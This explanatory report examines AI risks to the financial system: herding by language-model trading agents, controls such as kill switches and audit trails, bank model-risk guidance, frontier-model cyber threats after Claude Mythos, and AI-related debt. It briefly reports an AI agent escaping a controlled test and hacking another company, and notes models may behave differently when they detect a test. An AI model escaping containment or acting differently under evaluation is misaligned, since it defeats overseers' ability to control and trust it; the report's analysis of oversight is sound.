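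Simulated traders also tend to be more alike than real ones. Funds give their agents different instructions, data and risk limits, and some have staff who can overrule them. In 2025, the Bank found that specialist trading firms and some hedge funds mostly developed their models in-house, and that no single technique was generally the best. These differences should keep r lower in real markets than in an experiment with twenty copies of one language model. But if firms replace specialised tools with a few general-purpose models, real markets will become more like these experiments.

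The models may also recognise the test. Many textbooks describe the famous experiments on bubbles and herding, and a model trained on these descriptions may give the textbook answer but behave less sensibly in a situation that nobody has written about. Models also change quickly, so a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the agents that funds are using at the end of 2026.

Central banks are now building a simulation of their own. In a letter that Parliament published in April 2026, the Bank of England said its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sales during market stress, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed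 rules, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The central banks aim to find out what causes correlated decisions, whether stress amplifies them and what might reduce them. The BIS has yet to publish results.

Project Logos would be most useful if it varied one cause of similarity at a time. Researchers could first give every fund the same model, and then change the models, the instructions and the news each fund receives in separate runs. They could also let the funds borrow, so that losses force some to sell. If changing the model made little difference but changing the instructions made a large one, supervisors would learn that buying models from several developers gives little protection and that they should focus more on what firms tell their agents to do.

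### How securities regulators control automated trading

Securities regulators developed their four main controls on automated trading for much simpler software, but the controls usually apply to any automated order, whether it comes from a language model or a short list of rules.

**Pre-trade limits** stop dangerous orders before they reach the market. The SEC requires brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. EU rules require trading firms to limit the price, value and number of their orders.

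**Kill switches** let a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The US trading firm Knight Capital showed why this matters in August 2012, when its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

**Circuit breakers** pause trading in the whole market or in one share. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020.

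**Audit trails** let regulators reconstruct what happened in a market. When US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account. The SEC then ordered exchanges and brokers to create a single record of orders across US share and options markets.

Pre-trade limits and kill switches work best when the problem is at a single firm. If twenty funds each have a limit of £60 million and their agents each sell £50 million of the same bond, every order is within its fund's limit, although the total is £1 billion. Each fund also has little reason to use its kill switch, because its own agent is working as intended.

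Circuit breakers pause trading when prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. But they act only after the fall, and traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it begins. A pause helps mainly by giving people time to reconsider and find buyers. AI agents with the same model and the same information after a 15-minute pause may continue selling.

### Counterparts for fleets of AI agents

Some of these controls could also work for large numbers of agents that run on one developer's model, including agents that move deposits or make payments instead of trading.

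Pre-trade limits have the clearest counterpart, since a bank can limit how much an agent may transfer in a day or require its owner to approve transfers above a certain amount. The bank can do this better than the developer, which can limit how often an agent uses its model but may not know how much money each action involves. Business Quarter reported that some financial institutions have already restricted third parties' automated access to customers' accounts. As with trading, these limits protect each account but do little to prevent a million small withdrawals.

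A developer could also provide a kill switch, by suspending one customer's agents or withdrawing a faulty version of its model. Withdrawing a version would stop it at every firm that uses it through the developer, which no individual firm can do. But cancelling a trading program's orders leaves the firm with whatever the program has already bought, and stopping agents is likely to leave more complicated tasks half-finished. For example, an agent that had sold shares to pay for bonds might be stopped before it bought the bonds. Withdrawing the model from every customer at once could also cause the kind of outage that supplier oversight is meant to prevent. A practical kill switch would need a safe way to stop each task and, ideally, a tested older version to take over. A developer's kill switch would not work for an open-weight model that firms run on their own computers.

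Circuit breakers are harder to copy. A stock market has a public price and a small number of exchanges that can stop trading. There is no comparable measure of what a developer's agents are doing, and no single place that all their actions pass through. A developer might notice that thousands of agents had suddenly begun to sell the same asset, but only by examining its customers' confidential activity. It would also have to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether the agents were all making a mistake or all responding correctly to bad news.

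Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, suggested exploring a market-wide mechanism to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also suggested that AI trading agents' goals could include public policy objectives. An agent might then sell more slowly in a crisis. But a fund owes its duty to its investors, who would lose money if their agent waited while others sold. Requiring agents to have such goals would probably work only if the requirement applied to every fund.

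Audit trails offer the most benefit for the least disruption. To use them, regulators would need to connect the record a developer may have of what an AI agent read and decided with the exchange's record of what the agent bought. When an algorithm makes an investment decision, EU rules already require the firm to report this and give a code that identifies the algorithm. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that use the same model report different ones.

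Regulators could add a field to trade reports for the developer and version of any general-purpose model that made the decision to trade. If a bond fell sharply, they could see what share of the sales came from agents using the same model, and compare those agents' trades with trades made at the same time by firms that used a different model or none. This would be close to the direct indicator of herding that the FSB lacked in 2025, though it would not prove that the model caused the sales. Firms would also need clear instructions on how to report systems that combine several models. The same field in payment records would help banks find out whether agents caused a sudden withdrawal of deposits.

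## How bank examiners check AI models

Trade and payment records can show which model made a decision, but not whether the bank had good reason to trust that model. Banks test and approve their models through a process called model risk management, and examiners check how well they do it. In 2026, US authorities loosened their guidance for ordinary models and excluded generative AI and AI agents from it. One of the authorities then covered generative AI and agents in a separate framework for its examiners.

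### The 2011 guidance and effective challenge

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC (2026).

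The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. A formula that turns a borrower's income and debts into a probability of default is a model. Models may cause losses because they are wrong or because the bank misuses them, for instance by applying a formula built on data from salaried borrowers to people who run their own businesses.

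Under the guidance, the people who build a model should state its purpose, document its design, show that the data suit the task, and test it in ordinary and extreme conditions. People who neither built the model nor use it should normally validate it before the bank relies on it. The bank should then review it at least once a year. The board and senior managers assign these responsibilities and make sure someone has the authority to restrict a model that fails.

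The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives, one who cannot follow the mathematics will miss errors, and one whom the head of trading can ignore will have little effect. The bank also cannot leave the job to the model's users, because they seldom object to errors in their favour. A trading desk will soon complain if a model undervalues its positions, but it may say nothing if the model overvalues them.

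Validators examine whether the design makes sense, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with what happened. This comparison can be very precise. For example, a bank might estimate each day the trading loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, it should see two or three losses above its estimate. If it sees ten, either the model understates the risk or the bank has been extremely unlucky. With an accurate model and independent days, the chance of ten or more is about one in 4,000.

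An examiner can judge the validators' work from records of what they found and what managers changed as a result, without rebuilding the model. If a validation team has approved every model for five years without asking for a change, the examiner has good reason to look more closely.

### Why foundation models are hard to validate

The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate the models they bought just as they did the models they built. This was already difficult with a vendor's credit score. It is harder with a foundation model, because the bank usually can't see the training data and so can't check whether they represent its customers. Few UK firms say they have deep knowledge of the AI they buy.

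The vendor may also change the model. Under the 2011 guidance, a material change needs fresh validation, and a bank that adjusts a model should run the old and new versions side by side against real outcomes. A bank can do this with a vendor's model only if the vendor gives notice and keeps both versions available long enough to compare them. Suppose validation takes eight weeks and the vendor releases a new version every three months. The validators then spend 32 weeks a year on one model, and they finish validating each version only about five weeks before the next is released.

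Open-ended outputs cause a different problem. A default model's forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but a chatbot's reply to an upset customer may have no single correct answer, so someone has to judge it. Rare failures make this expensive. Suppose a bank wants to be 95% confident that its chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. If *n* randomly chosen test conversations produce no failures, *n* must be large enough that:

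(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 30,000 conversations. At one a minute, a reviewer would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A new version of the model would require another review. The bank might use a second language model as the reviewer, but Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes. The 2011 guidance warned that agreement between a model and a benchmark can give a bank false comfort.

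How hard it is to validate a language model depends heavily on the task. If a bank uses one only to copy invoice numbers from scanned documents, each output is either right or wrong, and a clerk can check a sample in an afternoon. Validators can therefore learn a good deal about one narrow use of a foundation model, even if they know little about the model as a whole.

### The April 2026 guidance

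On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The table compares the FDIC's version of the old text with the new text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it do not count |
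| Size of bank | In the FDIC's version, mainly $1 billion in assets or more | Mainly over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with extra controls if it is not feasible | Usual, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first |
| Vendors' models | Validate them like the bank's own | The principles still apply, although vendors may withhold code, data and methods |

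The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that does not comply will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The authorities can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They also withdrew some of the examiners' material, including the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

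A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says banks should rely on their existing risk management to choose controls for them. The old guidance also fit language models poorly because it covered only methods with quantitative outputs, though it said banks should apply a rigorous control process to more qualitative methods too.

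The authorities promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A month later, Goodwin, another law firm, took the OCC's regular risk report as a sign that guidance on governing AI was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The title uses the federal government's new term for AI and doesn't refer to machines that surpass human intelligence. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) explained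 that the order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in documents and official communications but left existing laws unchanged. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

The OCC uses "SI" to cover the technologies that US law already defined as artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Examiners can hardly inspect a system's promise, so they presumably still rely mostly on the old definition. An international bank may now have to describe the same chatbot as SI to its US examiner and as AI to its British one.

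The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, because the April guidance still covers other AI models. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars, and two components appear in two pillars each.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it fails | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
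| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; legal compliance; privacy; management of data; model risk management; human approval and supervision |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; reporting and transparency; performance monitoring; human approval and supervision |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
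| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Many of these would appear in a review of any bank software. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what they might involve for AI. Before deploying an agent, a bank may write down the agent's purpose, which data and systems it can use, what it must not do and when a person should review or suspend it. Data governance may extend to the system's prompts, outputs and logs. Security staff may treat each of an agent's permissions as another opening for an attacker. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average results.

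A review of operational resilience may cover outside AI agents that reach the bank through its own channels. An examiner could therefore ask how the bank would cope if its customers' agents all tried to withdraw deposits at once, even though the bank neither built nor bought those agents.

### A payments agent and a drafting model

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stronger as the potential consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify each use of AI by those consequences, by how much power the AI has to act and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

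Suppose a bank has a simple agent that pays suppliers (the figures here are invented). The agent pays any invoice that matches an order and is for less than $20,000. It makes 3,000 payments a day, averaging $4,000 each, or $12 million in total. The bank also rents one of the most capable language models on the market, but uses it only to draft internal memos. The table applies five of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists for classifying risk.

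| Factor | Payments agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Money leaves the bank | A memo contains a mistake |
| Reversibility | Low once the recipient has withdrawn the money | High until someone acts on the memo |
| Autonomy | Pays without approval | A person edits every draft |
| Permissions | Can send payments | Can read some documents and write text |
| Explainability | High, because staff can read the rules | Low |

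The payments agent belongs in the higher risk tier because the drafting model looks worse only on explainability. If a fraudster changes the suppliers' account numbers and nobody notices for a quarter of the working day, the agent will send $3 million to the wrong accounts while following every rule. Yet the agent might not count as a model under the April guidance, because its rules aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

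The higher tier should lead to stronger controls, but they need to be practical. In a human-in-the-loop control, a person approves an action before it happens. One employee who approved all 3,000 payments in an eight-hour day would have less than ten seconds for each, barely enough time to check it. If the bank held only payments to new or changed accounts for approval, and these made up 2% of the total, the employee would have eight minutes for each of the 60. For the rest, the bank could use a human-on-the-loop control, in which a person watches the flow of payments and can stop it.

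The drafting model needs much less. The OCC used AI in a similar way to prepare the framework itself, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. But the rating should change if the use changes. If loan officers start pasting the model's summaries into credit files without reading the originals, its errors can affect who gets a loan. The software will be the same, so the bank will notice the change only if it tracks how staff use the model.

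### The UK and Singapore

The UK's model risk principles, which the PRA brought into force in May 2024, are closer to the US guidance of 2011. They cover how banks identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and limit the damage from faulty ones. They apply to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so it can include a language model that writes credit assessments. A bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its overall management of model risk, so an examiner knows whom to question.

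Singapore has taken a third approach, with guidance specifically about AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover all financial institutions, not just banks, and explicitly include generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how material each use is, and apply controls from development to retirement.

The UK and Singapore both give technical complexity more weight than the OCC's principle does. UK banks rate models on materiality and complexity, and the Singapore proposal uses impact, complexity and the institution's reliance on the AI. The payments agent would score low on complexity and high on the other measures. Its overall rating can still be right, as long as a low score for complexity can't cancel out a high one for impact. Complexity does matter for deciding how much work the validators will have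 to do.

### Whether existing rules are enough

The OCC says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and that banks do not need a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept. A faulty lending model, for example, creates credit risk, and a payments agent that fails creates operational risk. Banks already have staff and procedures for both. A separate AI department could easily duplicate their work while knowing less about loans or payments.

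Broad categories can also be dangerous. In the early 2000s, for example, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as similarly safe, whether it was ordinary company debt or a complicated bundle of mortgage securities (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). An "AI risk" category that included both the payments agent and the drafting model would repeat the mistake.

The speed of change in AI is another reason to rely on general principles. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the authorities left generative AI out of the April guidance because any fixed framework would become outdated, not necessarily because banks could leave it ungoverned. The OCC plans to update its own framework regularly.

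The framework arguably leaves gaps. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). An examiner who finds a badly tested AI agent can raise the problem, but must connect it to an existing rule or an unsafe practice. The framework also guides only OCC examiners, not those at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

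American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that the April guidance left bankers to work out many of the problems of AI, especially agents, for themselves. It cited a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, which is less alarming than it looks because few people used generative AI in 2021. The complaint about agents was fair, and the November framework answers only part of it, because examiners now have a list of things to look for but banks still have no standard to meet.

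The most serious gap concerns shared models. The April guidance calls it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, including the effects of common data and assumptions, but the OCC's framework says it implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. Suppose a bank uses one vendor's model in forty places and records the risks under credit, compliance, operations and fraud. Each department may manage its own share properly while nobody notices that a single bad update could affect all forty uses. To avoid this, the bank needs an inventory that lists the underlying model and version for each use, not a new risk category. The OCC could reasonably expect such an inventory from every large bank. The inventories would also help supervisors find models that many banks share.

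### Independent validation inside an AI developer

Validators at a bank can test how a foundation model performs a particular task, but only someone with access to the developer's systems can find out much about the model itself. The 2011 guidance treats a model's developer as an important source of information, but not as an objective one or the only one a validator should use. Most firms that rent a foundation model have little information about it beyond what the developer provides. Independent validation at the developer could supply some of what is missing, and it would need to meet the three conditions for effective challenge.

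Incentives are a bigger problem at a developer than at a bank. A bank that approves a bad credit model loses its own money, so its managers have some reason to want the model's flaws found. If a frontier model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer, so the developer's managers may accept more risk than outsiders would. It would help to give validators a separate reporting line and pay that doesn't depend on release dates, but the company would still gain from releasing a model early. At least some validators should therefore answer to someone outside the company.

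A validator needs access to the model as well as skill. One who can only send questions to the finished product sees only the answers that the developer's filters let through. To learn what the model could do if those filters failed, the validator needs a version without them. To find abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal, the validator may need to give the model extra training or better tools. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the validator should be able to study its internal workings and compare test results with records of real use. Records of the training data would help to show whether it included the test questions.

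Validators could do this work on the developer's own computers, much as examiners work inside the largest banks, so that nobody has to copy a valuable and possibly dangerous model. Validators would still need enough computing power, and a developer that wanted a lenient review could give them too little.

Influence means that validators can delay a model or limit its use. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has fixed them, except under very tight constraints. The equivalent rule for an AI developer should apply before its own staff begin to rely on a model, because they may use it to write code or run experiments months before customers see it. A review that starts just before the public launch would come too late for those uses, and reviewers would be under the most pressure to approve the model.

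Validators at a developer would not be able to check everything that validators at a bank can, because nobody can yet explain a frontier model's answers as fully as a credit formula's. The April guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparisons with other models when checking a model's theory is impractical. Outcomes analysis transfers better. Before release, a developer could record how often it expects users to get past the model's safeguards or an agent to exceed its permissions. The validators could then compare these forecasts with what happened over the next six months. If incidents were ten times as common as predicted, they would have good evidence that the developer's tests were missing something, even if nobody could yet explain the failures.

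## Warnings about frontier models in 2026

Bank examiners check the models a bank uses, but a frontier model can also endanger a bank that has never used it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. Until then, financial authorities had mostly asked how banks used AI, but over the next few months they began to ask what the developers' models could do and whether the boom in AI investment could end in a crash.

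### The first weeks after Claude Mythos

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It warned that the model might enable cyber-attacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave early access to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners it named.

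On the same day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

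A week later, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications of Mythos quickly (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). The Bank planned to discuss the model at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026)). The group includes the chief executives of the UK's eight largest banks and officials from the Treasury, the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre (The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*). On 22 April, the group said that the financial sector was prepared for Mythos and other frontier models (Reuters' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*).

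It is hard to see how the group could have been sure, because at the end of May British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own systems. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to let them try it but that access seemed to be held up by a process with the US administration (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026)). Seers, also of Reuters, reported that the administration had at one point restricted the model to US nationals. The group may have meant that banks had good general plans for cyber-attacks, which would be useful but would not show which of their systems the model could break into.

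In May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said in a joint statement that boards should understand the risks, and that firms should fix flaws faster, check their suppliers and be able to recover quickly. They also suggested that firms consider automated defences that could keep up with AI-driven attacks. A bank could do most of this without access to Mythos.

### How faster discovery threatens many banks at once

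Most large programs contain security flaws that nobody has found yet. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker and often gives it 90 days to write a fix, called a patch, before publishing the flaw. Customers then test and install the patch.

This system depends on attackers being slow. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026). The board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. It also expected models to find many more flaws, which could force banks to either leave some unpatched or install patches without proper testing.

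Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank can properly test and install 50 patches a month, and that 1% of them cause an outage anyway. When 40 patches arrive each month, the bank keeps up and has an outage about every two and a half months. If 100 arrive each month and the bank keeps testing them properly, it will have 300 uninstalled patches after six months. If it instead halves the testing time per patch to install all 100, and this doubles the failure rate to 2%, it will have two outages a month, five times as many as before, even if no one attacks it.

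Many banks use the same operating systems, open-source components and suppliers, so a single flaw can expose all of them at once. They would then all ask the same supplier for help, which might not have enough staff to respond. A supplier might also shut down a service as a precaution, which would interrupt its customers' work just as an attack would. A faulty patch can do similar damage, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

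In its July *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described three ways in which the risk could develop.

| Scenario | Models and attackers | Financial firms | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Models' ability to attack neither improves nor spreads quickly | Major firms and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching, and dependence on a few AI companies for defence |
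| Middle case | Models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own | Large firms adapt, but many smaller ones lag behind | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms |
| Worst case | Models improve rapidly and criminals soon get hold of them | Firms adapt too slowly, and known flaws pile up | Attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments and trading |

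The Bank did not say how likely each of the three scenarios was, but it expected banks to need faster and more frequent patching in all of them. A bank can therefore hire staff and improve its testing now without knowing which scenario will happen.

### The European warning and the ECB's letter

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its rating of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It published its warning on 7 July. The ESRB was concerned about attackers' growing advantage over defenders and about differences between institutions, because small banks have less money and fewer specialists, and trouble at the weakest institutions could affect the others.

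The ESRB was also concerned about differences in access between countries. The leading AI developers are outside the EU, so European banks might have to wait for models that American banks could already use to check their systems. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU and its member states access to new frontier models. It warned that access for only some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

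On the same day, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, asked each bank's chief executive for an action plan by 31 October. The request came in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter from Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board. The letter went to all 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

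Each plan had to list specific measures and the money, staff and deadlines for them. The most urgent measures were to patch faster, detect intruders better and check that suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, banks were to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from attacks. Buch also told them to fix the weaknesses that the ECB had already found in inspections and in a 2024 cyber stress test. In Buch's view, the models made existing risks larger and faster-moving rather than creating entirely new ones, so banks that had put off fixing old weaknesses were now in more danger from them.

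The ECB said it would compare the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks. To free up bank staff, it postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. This was probably sensible, since the people who fill in the questionnaire may also be needed to fix the systems. But it delayed the ECB's regular figures by five months when the ECB had particular reason to want them. The action plans only partly replace these figures, because each bank writes its own plan and can choose to say little about its worst systems.

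The EU's three supervisory authorities then issued a joint statement telling all the financial firms they cover to set up ways of managing the risk of AI-assisted attacks "without delay", according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that finds flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. The Bank of England said in July that it was unclear which group would benefit more, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. The ESRB expected defenders to benefit eventually, but thought attackers would have the advantage until banks adapted, which could take several years.

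There is good evidence that AI can help defenders. The Bank of England reported that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May update covered 26, most of which frontier models had found by scanning the company's code. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software.

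The Mozilla figure is the most encouraging because it counts repairs. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about only 1,596 of the 23,019 possible flaws it had found, or 7%. People have to check that each flaw is real and then write a patch. Banks have a harder job than Mozilla, which controls its own browser and can send its users an update. A bank with a twenty-year-old payment system may have to wait for a supplier's patch and then test it against dozens of connected systems.

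The evidence that these models could help attackers comes mostly from controlled tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that recent models could complete both of its harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to complete a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests do not show that a model could get past a bank's security team. The Bank of England advised firms not to assume that such limits on the models' abilities would last.

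Defenders' one clear advantage in 2026 was that some of them got the best models first. The Bank cited evidence that open-weight models might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. If this holds for Mythos, open-weight models of similar ability would appear between August and December 2026. The ECB's deadline of 31 October, well inside that period, was for plans, not finished repairs. British banks had also lost more than seven weeks by the end of May.

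Anthropic has since opened Project Glasswing to more security teams, which can apply for one of three levels of access. Potential attackers are also gaining access to capable models. In November, the Bank of England listed open-weight models among the areas where AI had advanced most since July. It warned that such models could be cheaper to run and that users could more easily remove their safeguards, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

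### The August letter to the G20

As chair of the FSB, Bailey also writes to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The April letter named government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit as the areas to watch. The letter published on 31 August gave much more attention to AI. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* described this as a departure from the previous two letters.

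Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He argued that it could damage confidence throughout the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few technology suppliers (Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026)). He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild their most important systems from "bare metal" (Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026)). This means reinstalling everything on empty computers, in case an attacker has tampered with the existing software.

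The more unusual part of the letter was about AI developers. According to Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026), Bailey wrote that many countries had no protocols "to manage the development, release and deployment" of advanced models. He asked governments to make safe release a priority. In *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, PYMNTS interpreted this as a call to move safety controls from the banks that face the risk to the companies that build the models.

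Controls on release would not be enough. Seers reported that in July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Rules about which customers could use the model would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. Bailey did not mention the incident in his letter, but he referred to the development of models as well as their release, and development would cover such a test.

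### AI companies' valuations and debt

AI companies could also harm the financial system by disappointing their investors. In the August letter, Bailey warned that high valuations, borrowing by investors and optimism about AI could make a fall in share prices much worse (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

By June 2026, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022. The Bank of England put the S&P 500 at about half the value of the world's stock markets, so those AI companies were worth about a quarter of all listed shares. If their share prices fell by 40% and nothing else changed, the world's stock markets would lose about 10% of their value.

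Other shares would probably fall too, because some investors have borrowed to buy them. According to Regulation Tomorrow, Bailey's examples of this borrowing included leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to multiply the daily return on shares. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that aims for twice the daily return, and the fund borrows another $100 million to hold $200 million of shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $180 million and the investors' money shrinks to $80 million. The fund should now hold only twice that amount, or $160 million, so it has to sell $20 million of shares, which pushes prices down further.

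Bailey paid particular attention to the growing investments that AI and cloud companies make in each other. The Bank of England calls some of these deals "circular financing". For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's services. The cloud company reports this as sales, although the money was originally its own. Investors may take these sales as a sign of strong demand for AI. If the developer fails to attract enough paying customers, the cloud company loses a large buyer and much of its investment at the same time.

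Debt is a newer problem, because until 2025 the largest technology companies could pay for most of their AI investment out of their own income. Five of them, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. In December 2025, analysts expected these five to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 the forecast was over $1 trillion. They owed only 3% of outstanding US dollar debt with high credit ratings at the end of 2025, but issued more than 15% of new such debt in the first months of 2026.

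The Bank of England's November estimates were larger still. Morningstar reported that the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments are hard to assess because another company does the borrowing. For instance, that company might borrow to build a data centre while a hyperscaler promises to rent it or cover some of the losses. The debt does not appear in the hyperscaler's accounts, but the hyperscaler may still have to pay if the project fails.

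Some of the debt may also outlast what it pays for. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre and repays $1 billion a year. If the building cannot support the latest chips after six years, the company still owes $4 billion, but its main asset earns much less. The Bank noted that most of the borrowing had so far paid for buildings. But JP Morgan expected chips to need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years, and chips may wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings.

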